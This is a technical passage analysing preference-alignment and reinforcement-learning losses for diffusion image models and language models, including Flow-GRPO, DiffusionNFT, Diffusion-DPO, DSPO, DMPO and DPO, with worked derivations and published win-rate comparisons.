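The training loss has two terms. The first is the flow-matching loss multiplied by the advantage A, and the second is the KL penalty. If the method reuses images from an older model, it replaces the first term with −A · exp(ℓ_old − ℓ_θ), where ℓ_old and ℓ_θ are the weighted flow-matching errors of the older and current models on the image. The exponential takes the place of the likelihood ratio in PPO.

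If the network predicts a velocity of −1.0 for a pixel whose correct velocity is −1.6, an advantage of +1 pulls the prediction towards −1.6, and an advantage of −1 pushes it away equally strongly. Classical reward-weighted regression differs from this method because its weights, such as exp(A/β), are always positive, so the model is still trained to imitate bad images, only more weakly.

The loss requires only finished images, which any sampler can produce, including a deterministic one. The number of sampling steps also doesn't have to match the number of noise levels used in training. In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues generated images in 14 steps and trained on six noise levels per image.

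The evidence lower bound gives the weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t, but Xue and colleagues found that w(t) = 1 and w(t) = t worked better, and used the latter. As the noise disappears, the weight from the bound grows without limit, whereas w(t) = t shrinks to zero. Reweighting the noise levels doesn't change the minimiser of the pretraining loss for a fully flexible network, because the network can fit each level separately. It does change the updates during alignment, so the loss that performed best there differs considerably from the likelihood objective that motivated it.

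### One derivation for three methods

DiffusionNFT, a method by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, also trains on noised copies of finished images. It converts each image's reward into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image, and forms two mixtures of the old model's velocity and the new one:

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

L_NFT = E[ r · ‖v⁺ − (ε − x_0)‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − (ε − x_0)‖² ]

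In this formula, β controls how far the model moves, not the strength of a KL penalty. The mixture v⁻ contains the network's change with its sign reversed, so fitting v⁻ to bad images pushes the network away from them. Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and capacity, the best network is v_old plus a multiple of the direction from the old model to one trained only on the good images. They present the method as an alternative to policy gradients that doesn't require a likelihood.

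In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT from the usual reward objective with its KL penalty. On this basis, they dispute that the methods fall into two kinds.

The derivation avoids the missing likelihood by using whole denoising paths. The probability of a path under one model has no simple formula, but the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same path does, provided that both samplers inject the same amount of noise. Xu and colleagues insert this ratio into the reward objective and assume that each update is small. Let Δv = v_θ − v_old be the change in the network's velocity. The resulting loss has two terms. The first is a learning term that multiplies Δv by the advantage and by the random noise the sampler injected, and the second contains the squared size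 of Δv.

The learning term amounts to trial and error. If a run ended in a good image, the model moves towards whatever random perturbations occurred on the way. Most of those perturbations had little to do with the result, so the signal is very noisy. The remedy uses the value function V_t(x), which is the expected advantage of the finished image when a run passes through x at noise level t. Its slope ∇V_t shows in which direction x would have to move for better images to follow. Xu and colleagues prove that putting the slope in place of the random noise keeps the expected gradient and lowers the variance. If the sampler exactly reverses the forward process, Bayes' rule gives a formula for the slope:

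∇V_t(x_t) = −((1 − t)/t) · E[ A(x_0) · g | x_t ], with g = (ε − x_0) − v_old(x_t, t)

The quantity g is the correct velocity for one clean image minus the old model's prediction, and a single finished image is enough to estimate the slope. Expanding the squares in the two forward-process losses shows that both contain it. The table omits weights that depend only on the noise level and terms that do not depend on the network.

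| Method | Learning term | Squared term |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | A · Δv · (random noise of one step) | A · ‖Δv‖² |
| Advantage Weighted Matching | −2A · Δv · g | A · ‖Δv‖² |
| DiffusionNFT, divided by β² | −(2/β)(2r − 1) · Δv · g | ‖Δv‖² |

Since 2r − 1 is an advantage scaled to between −1 and 1, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT have the same learning term up to a constant. At the start of an update, Δv is zero and the squared term has no gradient, so both methods move the model in the same direction. Once the model has moved, the squared term makes them differ. In DiffusionNFT it is always positive, which keeps the network near the old model and gives the loss a minimum. In Advantage Weighted Matching it is negative for bad images, so the KL penalty has to keep the network near the old model.

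Xu and colleagues conclude that the forward-process methods train faster than Flow-GRPO because they have lower variance, not because they follow a different principle. This agrees with the noisy-target theorem. When the sampler exactly reverses the forward process, the noise in Flow-GRPO's estimate has variance A²(1 − t)/(2tΔt) per dimension, which is the squared advantage A² times the small-step value of κ. On a real model, the random-noise estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the estimate from a single finished image.

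The unifying derivation explains the form of the losses but leaves open their weights, which matter a great deal in practice. The reward objective implies a weight of (1 − t)/t on the low-variance learning term, which grows without limit near the clean image, and training with that weight failed. Xu and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the update size stay bounded at every noise level. Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT already meet this requirement, but Flow-GRPO doesn't.

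Zheng and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to variance for preferring the forward process. In pretraining, the velocities at all noise levels belong to one distribution of clean images. A method that adjusts individual denoising steps doesn't enforce this, so the network could degenerate into a chain of separate bell curves that no forward process would produce. The proof by Xu and colleagues works in continuous time and assumes that the old model's velocities are accurate, so it cannot rule out this degeneration when the steps are coarse.

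If variance is the whole explanation, the pretraining loss isn't special, and a loss with even less noise should be better. Xu and colleagues construct such a loss by estimating the slope at x_t from an average over all images in the group, with more weight on those that could plausibly have turned into x_t when noised. They prove that, with suitable settings, this estimate is unbiased and has variance no higher than the single-image estimate. Because the network no longer learns from one clean image at a time, the method resembles pretraining less than Advantage Weighted Matching does.

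### The bound in Diffusion-DPO

The theorem about noisy targets doesn't apply to Diffusion-DPO, whose loss compares errors in predicting the noise added to a clean image. Its gradient is even closer to pretraining than the logistic formula suggests. Let D be the rise in the winner's error relative to the reference model, minus the same rise for the loser, and let k = β·T·w(t). Then

∇L = k · σ(k·D) · [∇e_θ(x_w) − ∇e_θ(x_l)]

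Each Diffusion-DPO update is the pretraining gradient on the winning image minus the pretraining gradient on the losing one, with the same kind of weight as in ordinary DPO. Advantage Weighted Matching would produce an update of the same form if one image had a positive advantage and the other a negative one. It is therefore hard to argue that Advantage Weighted Matching keeps the pretraining loss but Diffusion-DPO abandons it.

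Diffusion-DPO does not use the exact DPO loss. The exact version would average the model's margin for the winner over the whole denoising path and then apply the logistic loss, whereas Diffusion-DPO applies the logistic loss at single random steps and averages the results. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this per-step loss as an upper bound on the path-level objective. Zhu and colleagues state the opposite, that the original DPO loss is an upper bound on Diffusion-DPO's.

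Li and colleagues' version is correct because it follows from Jensen's inequality. If a path has two steps with margins of +2 and −2, their losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. The loss at the average margin of 0 is 0.69. The direction matters because reducing an upper bound limits how large the exact loss can be, which reducing a lower bound would not do.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so all margins are zero and the bound is exact. As the margins begin to differ between steps, a gap opens between the bound and the exact loss. While the margins are small, this gap is about one eighth of their variance. The method also substitutes noised copies of a training image for its unobserved denoising path. A bound and the exact loss can have different minima, so the approximation could affect the final model as well as the speed of training. Zhu and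 colleagues argue that it does, but they rely on comparisons of finished models and do not calculate how far the minimum shifts.

### How DSPO modifies score matching

Zhu and colleagues derive DSPO by asking what score a model would have if it produced only images that people prefer. Bayes' rule splits this score into two parts:

∇ log p(x_t | preferred) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(preferred | x_t)

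The first part is the ordinary score that pretraining teaches. For the second, they use the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r_w − r_l). The gradient of its logarithm with respect to the winning image is (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) · ∇r_w. To avoid training a reward model, they borrow DPO's implicit reward, β log(p_θ/p_ref), here for one denoising step. The gradient of this reward is proportional to −β(ε_θ − ε_ref), where ε_θ and ε_ref are the noise predictions of the two models. Putting both parts into a score-matching loss and dropping factors that depend on the noise level gives

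L_DSPO = ‖ (ε_θ − ε) − βγ · (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) · (ε_θ − ε_ref) ‖²

γ controls the strength of the preference term, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 1. All noise predictions outside σ are for the winning image. Without the preference term, this would be SFT on the winning images.

The preference term turns out to be very small. Let h stand for β(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) and treat it as fixed. Minimising the loss then means fitting the network's prediction to

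ε + (h/(1 − h)) · (ε − ε_ref)

so the target lies slightly beyond the true noise, on the side away from the reference model. Since h cannot exceed β, which was 0.001 in the experiments, the shift is at most about 0.1% of the distance between the true noise and the reference prediction. Moreover, ε_θ equals ε_ref at the start of training, so the preference term vanishes and the first update is an SFT step with a slightly smaller size. After that, it only amplifies the change that SFT has begun. If the training code follows the published formula, DSPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is almost the same as SFT on preferred images. Li and colleagues likewise describe it as weak alignment, similar to SFT.

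In DSPO, the rejected image affects the target only through the weight 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). This weight changes the size of the adjustment, but only the preferred image and the reference model determine its direction. Diffusion-DPO, in contrast, trains the model to denoise the rejected image less accurately. DSPO still relies on methods borrowed from language models, because its implicit reward is the same comparison of denoising errors that Diffusion-DPO uses.

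The full derivation also contains a factor B(t) in front of (ε_θ − ε), which sets the balance between imitation and preference at each noise level. Zhu and colleagues omit it to simplify the loss and because of their experimental findings. Without it, the loss no longer exactly matches the score they set out to learn.

The DSPO paper supports its method with a theorem that DSPO's gradient has the same direction as that of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The theorem assumes that the training images come from the model itself, but training used fixed pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which other models had generated. The theorem also takes the true data distribution as the reference model and requires γ = 1/(2β). Training used β = 0.001 and γ = 1, but at that β the theorem requires γ = 500. It therefore applies to a version of DSPO with a far stronger preference term, and provides little information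 about the version that was trained.

For SDXL, Zhu and colleagues used another loss altogether. Besides replacing the true noise with the reference model's prediction, they omitted the factor (ε_θ − ε_ref), which left

L = (1 − σ(r_w − r_l))²

This formula compares the denoising errors of a winner and a loser, as Diffusion-DPO does, but with a square in place of the logarithm. It has no score-matching target, so good results for DSPO on SDXL are not evidence for keeping the pretraining loss.

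### The direction of the KL divergence

Li and colleagues offer a competing explanation for the weaknesses of Diffusion-DPO. They accept comparing denoising errors in pairs, but they think the loss measures the distance to the optimal distribution in the wrong direction. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_opt ‖ π_θ), averages over outputs of the optimal distribution and is large when the model gives too little probability to some of them. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt), averages over the model's outputs and is large when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the optimal distribution.

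The forward and reverse KL divergences are both zero if the model matches the optimal distribution exactly. If it can't, minimising them gives different models. Suppose 60% of the optimal outputs lie in a cluster around 0 and 40% in one around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can produce only a single bell curve. The forward KL is smallest for a wide curve centred on 4, where hardly any of the optimal outputs lie. The reverse KL is smallest for a narrow curve that covers the cluster at 0 and misses the one at 10.

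Li and colleagues prove that Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL, in a version extended from pairs to many samples from the reference model. The usual reward objective with a KL penalty equals −β times the reverse KL plus a constant. The two approaches therefore share an ideal solution and diverge only when the network cannot reach it. Their own method, Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization (DMPO), uses the reverse direction. With u for the margin that Diffusion-DPO calculates, the loss for a pair is

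L_DMPO = σ(u) · log[σ(u)/(1 − α)] + σ(−u) · log[σ(−u)/α]

The small number α keeps the best margin finite. At α = 0.01, the loss is lowest when the margin u is about 4.6. The forward version, cross-entropy with the same α, is lowest at the same margin. For a single pair, the choice between forward and reverse therefore changes only the size of the gradient at each margin. It can change where training ends only when the network is trained on many pairs and cannot reach the best margin for all of them.

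The theory behind DMPO also departs from practice. The link to the reward objective requires β = 1 and many samples from the reference model, but training used fixed pairs and a β of 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for SDXL. These β values absorb the number of steps and the noise weight. The DMPO loss is convex only over a limited range of margins, so Li and colleagues must assume that training stays within this range for the per-step loss to be a valid bound.

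Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with points on a plane, where the preferred points form two clusters, one with 60% of the points and the other with 40%. Diffusion-DPO avoided the undesirable region but spread its samples rather evenly, while DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. They regard this as more accurate alignment, but the gain in precision reduced variety, since the smaller cluster also consisted of preferred points.

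This diagnosis conflicts with the one behind DSPO. Pretraining approximates maximum likelihood, which minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. If the forward direction weakens Diffusion-DPO, returning to the pretraining loss would preserve the problem, and DSPO would suffer from it too because it is so close to SFT.

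## What mathematical analysis shows for language models

A language model computes the exact log-likelihood of its answers, which avoids the noisy targets and loose bounds that complicate the analysis of image models. Xue and colleagues treat language models as the case in which pretraining and reinforcement learning match. The gradient does have the same form in both stages, but the samples, the weights and the target distribution all change.

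### One gradient with different weights

Pretraining follows the average of ∇log π_θ(y) over the texts in its data. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the model's own outputs, E[r(y)] = Σ π_θ(y)·r(y), where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Only π_θ depends on the network's weights, and ∇π_θ equals π_θ·∇log π_θ, so

∇E[r(y)] = Σ π_θ(y)·r(y)·∇log π_θ(y) = E[r(y)·∇log π_θ(y)]

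Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change this average. The extra term is a multiple of Σ π_θ·∇log π_θ, the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that such a baseline typically reduces variance. The policy gradient E[A·∇log π_θ(y)] is therefore the pretraining gradient with each text weighted by its advantage A, averaged over the model's outputs instead of the data.

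Negative weights matter less when training on fresh samples from the model than on a fixed dataset. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With fresh samples and a baseline of zero, the policy gradient is the same as that of SFT on the model's own correct answers. A positive baseline gives wrong answers negative weights, but changing the baseline doesn't change the gradient's average direction. The model also generates a penalised answer less and less often, so that answer is penalised less often. On a fixed dataset, the baseline terms no longer cancel, and a constant negative weight can push an answer's log-probability down without limit.

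Pretraining and reward-based fine-tuning also stop at different points. For example, suppose a base model gives three possible answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. If training could adjust the score behind each probability separately, the policy gradient on each score would be the probability times the advantage: −0.30, +0.15 and +0.15. The pretraining gradient on each score is the answer's frequency in the data minus the model's probability for it. Pretraining therefore stops when the model matches the data, whereas the policy gradient reaches zero only when all the answers the model still gives have the same reward.

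*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good under the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers rewards that only distinguish right from wrong. Under these rewards, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as a model that has kept the full variety of correct answers.

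### The best aligned model has a higher pretraining loss

The KL penalty removes this indifference. Writing out the average reward minus the penalty gives

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r = β·log exp(r/β). With Z for the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt), where π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

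Since log Z does not depend on the network and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, π_opt is the unique best model.

For the three answers above and β = 1, multiplying each base probability by exp(r) gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z = 2.15. Dividing each of these by Z gives the optimal probabilities.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Log loss on base-model text |
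|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | about 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 13.6 |

The last column is the pretraining loss in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, on text drawn from the base model's own distribution. At β = 1, the average reward more than doubles and the loss rises by 0.27 nats. Every algorithm that reaches π_opt raises the loss by the same amount. Even plain SFT on a large sample from π_opt, which uses the same loss formula as pretraining, would end with a loss of 1.17.

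Real pretraining text does not follow the base model exactly, so its loss can rise or fall after alignment. Moving from the reference model to the optimum changes the average log loss on any collection of text by log Z minus the text's average reward divided by β. In the example, log Z is 0.77. Text with an average reward of 0.5 becomes less likely, while text with an average reward of 1 becomes more likely, and its loss falls by 0.23 nats. The aligned model is worse at predicting typical web text because such text scores low on the reward. A rise in pretraining loss does not by itself mean that the model's answers are worse or that developers chose a bad alignment loss.

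### Alignment as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π_opt as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes how plausible each output is before preferences are considered. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π_opt is the posterior.

Subtracting 2 from the rewards of all three answers changes none of the preferences and makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. The values of exp(r) are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that a judge accepts each answer. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.08, 0.11 and 0.10, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 again. Sampling from the base model and discarding the answers the judge rejects would produce the same distribution without further training, and would keep about 29% of the samples. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering and KL-penalised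 reinforcement learning as two ways of approximating a posterior. Reinforcement learning corresponds to variational inference, which searches for the network closest to the posterior.

From this they conclude that the method succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward contributes little. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while other ways of matching a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. If they are right, alignment differs less from pretraining than its name suggests, since both fit a model to a distribution.

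The Bayesian interpretation describes the optimum better than it describes actual training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the equivalence holds only as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at a chosen KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that a few ways of coding the penalty as a loss do not give the intended gradient on average. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as earlier experiments had found.

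### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Pretraining minimises the forward KL divergence, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence. This difference matters only when the network cannot match its target distribution. For example, the target might assign a probability of 49.5% to each of two good answers and 1% to gibberish, while a limited network can produce only two distributions.

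| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Gibberish | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| One-answer model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the one-answer model for giving answer B a probability of only 1%. Reverse KL penalises that model only slightly for this, but it does penalise the spread-out model for producing gibberish 30% of the time. This is why researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

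A practical reason for switching from forward to reverse KL is that forward KL requires samples from the target. In pretraining, the data are those samples, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that sampling from the target of reinforcement learning is intractable. Reverse KL requires only the model's own samples and the target's probabilities up to the constant Z.

It is tempting to blame reverse KL whenever an aligned model loses variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often the cause. The ratio between two outputs at the optimum is

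π_opt(a)/π_opt(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 for one answer over another multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the base model, however small β is. So a correct answer that the base model gave a hundred times less often than another, equally rewarded one remains a hundred times rarer. A network that matches this target exactly is just as concentrated as the target, whichever direction of the divergence is used.

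Replacing the penalty with its forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), doesn't reliably help either. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this changes the target rather than minimising a forward divergence to the old one. For the three answers and β = 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. This "mode-covering" penalty puts more probability on the highest-reward answer than the ordinary penalty does, although β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two objectives.

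Dymetman finds a separate cause of lost variety in the limits of the network. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers as β shrinks, which keeps all the variety the base model had among those answers. A real network cannot match this target exactly, and when β is small, the imperfect candidate with the fewest errors scores best on the objective. In Dymetman's example, three of five outputs are valid. One candidate is valid 93% of the time and nearly reproduces the ideal proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Below a β of about 0.064, the second candidate scores better. This account is compatible with GX-Chen's. In both, the loss of variety follows from the goal and the size of β, and does not depend on whether the loss formula resembles the pretraining loss.

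### DPO fixes only a margin

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 10%, then a model that gives the winner 20% and the loser 10% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 2% and 1%. The second model puts the other 97% of its probability on answers that no rater has seen, and the loss does not depend on which answers those are.

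*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states as a lemma that the DPO loss has more than one minimiser. Given one minimiser, multiplying the probabilities of all the answers in the data for a prompt by a common factor, and distributing the remaining probability among other answers in any way, gives another. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the optimum π_opt is one of these minimisers. But π_opt is the only solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, because that objective averages over everything the model might generate, so a drift towards bad answers would lower it.

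*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a defective version of the reward objective, in which the penalty counts only the answers that occur in the data. When the data contain two answers per prompt, some answer outside the data is likely to have at least as high a reward as those in it. In that case, every solution of the defective problem cuts the probability of both winner and loser to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. The sound and defective problems therefore lead to the same loss, but this doesn't prove that a DPO run ends at such a solution.

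### Gradient entanglement

Where training goes within this freedom depends on how the network's weights connect the two answers. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculated what one small DPO step does. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of winner and loser. Up to a common positive factor,

change in log π_θ(y_w) ≈ ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

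change in log π_θ(y_l) ≈ g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The inner product g_w·g_l measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. The winner becomes more likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the loser becomes less likely only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_l‖². The margin between them grows in every case. Three sets of invented numbers show the possible outcomes.

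| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the second row both answers become less likely, and in the third both become more likely, which is a problem if the loser is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. They observed that the loser's gradient is often longer than the winner's, as in the second row. When they trained two language models with DPO to summarise online posts, the log-likelihoods of winners and losers tended to fall together.

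The inner product tends to be large when the answers share many words. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. The winner became more likely when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". Its probability fell further as the shared ending got longer. The gradients pointed in opposite directions at the contrasting word but were often almost parallel at the shared words.

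### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers while the loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

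In one experiment, three language models were trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Training Meta's Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. This was benign because the probability went to variants of the same word, such as lower-case "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. This was catastrophic because "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, was among the words that gained most.

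These results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who proved that the winner's probability rises when answers are single words. Their proof assumes that only the network's last layer learns and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of words. Razin and colleagues let the earlier layers learn too. A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h and scores each possible next word by the inner product of h with that word's vector W. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_winner − W_loser, which raises the scores of words whose vectors point the same way.

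A simplified example with one-number vectors shows how training can favor the opposite word. In this example, the vector for "Yes" is +1, "No" is −1 and "Never", a stronger no, is −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1. This raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. The score of "No" therefore rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

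For longer answers, the analysis leads to a similarity score, which is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors minus the squared length of the winner's sum. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can move each hidden vector freely, but experiments supported the prediction. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a common preference dataset by the score, trained models on subsets from five points of the ranking, and found that a higher score always went with a larger fall in the winners' likelihood. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the predictor, did not predict the fall.

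The damage can be serious when the two answers in a pair are of the same kind. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, after correcting for length, prevented the drop without changing the DPO loss. Razin and colleagues add that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models.

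### Which part of DPO is at fault

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that many preference losses combine the same two log-likelihood gradients, with a positive weight on the winner's and a negative one on the loser's. The losses differ only in the size of these weights, which are always equal in DPO. In the second row of the table above, equal weights lower the likelihood of both answers. If the winner's weight were between 1.25 and 1.8 times the loser's, the winner's likelihood would rise and the loser's would fall. Chen and colleagues adjust the weights during training to stay within such a range. Adding a log-likelihood term for the winner also increases its relative weight. The range condition applies to one step at a time, so it can't be used to predict where a whole training run ends.

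*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) identifies a limitation in the minimum of the DPO loss itself, which better weights do not remove. The proof that DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning share a solution assumes a network that can represent every distribution. The paper gives an example with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number θ, which gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot make *a* more likely without making *b* less likely.

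Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between a and c. DPO raises θ until the model reproduces the preference for a over c, which lowers the probability of b, the best answer. With β = 2, and in the limit where only a and c are compared, θ ends at 0.5 and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88, even though the labels are correct and the supply of data is unlimited. KL-penalised reinforcement learning on the same model would lower θ, because its objective includes the reward of b, however rarely b occurs in the comparisons.

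## Comparisons between finished methods on image models

Advocates of keeping the pretraining loss rely mainly on comparisons between complete alignment methods. Researchers fine-tune the same base model with several methods, or download models that others have fine-tuned, and then score images made from the same prompts. These comparisons show which model scores best, but they are a poor way to find out why, because the methods usually differ in more than the loss. They may also differ in learning rate, training length, use of rejected images and, in reinforcement learning, how they generate the training images.

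### DSPO, SFT and Diffusion-DPO on an older model

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DSPO on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which contains about 850,000 image pairs once ties are removed. They generated images for prompts from three test sets, using the same number of denoising steps and guidance strength for every method, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They used scoring models to measure win rates against the base model.

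They trained the SFT model themselves but used the published versions of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO. Diffusion-KTO adapts another method from language models and learns from single images labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The table shows the results for Pick-a-Pic prompts. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing the CLIP model's representations of the two.

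| Win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5 (%) | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.2 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 61.2 | 76.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.6 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 58.8 | 63.6 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 71.4 | 84.4 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 77.0 |
| DSPO | 73.6 | 84.8 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 78.0 |

DSPO has the highest win rate on every score. Averaged over the five scores, it wins 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for SFT and 66.1% for Diffusion-DPO. Zhu and colleagues regard DSPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO as support for matching the pretraining and fine-tuning losses. But plain SFT on the preferred images achieves about 85% of the same gain, so most of the lead does not depend on DSPO's preference term. This fits the mathematical analysis, in which DSPO's loss is almost the same as SFT's.

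SFT keeps the pretraining loss and beats Diffusion-DPO on four of the five scores, so the table offers some support for the argument. But Diffusion-KTO, whose loss also comes from work on language models, has an average of 73.1%, close to that of SFT. Borrowing a loss from language models therefore cannot by itself explain Diffusion-DPO's weaker results on this base model.

The methods ranked similarly when Zhu and colleagues tested them on editing, where the model changes an existing picture according to a written instruction. On 1,000 examples scored by ImageReward, DSPO and SFT each won 61.1% of comparisons against the unaligned model. Diffusion-DPO won only 47.0%, slightly worse than the unaligned model. A training step took about as long with DSPO (4.18 minutes) as with Diffusion-DPO (4.15 minutes).

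### The opposite result on SDXL

The results were very different on SDXL, the stronger base model. The prompts and scoring models are the same as before, but the table includes MaPO instead of Diffusion-KTO.

| Win rate against SDXL (%) | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.8 | 40.6 | 23.2 | 44.8 | 34.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 75.2 | 76.2 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
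| MaPO | 54.4 | 69.6 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 61.4 |
| DSPO | 74.0 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 59.6 | 68.6 |

SFT made SDXL worse on all five scores, probably because SDXL's own images are better than those in Pick-a-Pic. A rater's choice shows only that one image was better than the other in its pair. Suppose SDXL's own images rate 8 out of 10, while the two images in a training pair rate 6 and 5. SFT trains SDXL to imitate the image rated 6, which is worse than what it already produces. The same training improves Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose own images might rate 4.

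Diffusion-DPO trained on the same collection and still improved SDXL. Its update is the pretraining gradient on the winner minus the pretraining gradient on the loser, so flaws that both images share tend to cancel. The remaining difference points from the worse image towards the better one, which can be useful even if the model already produces better images than both.

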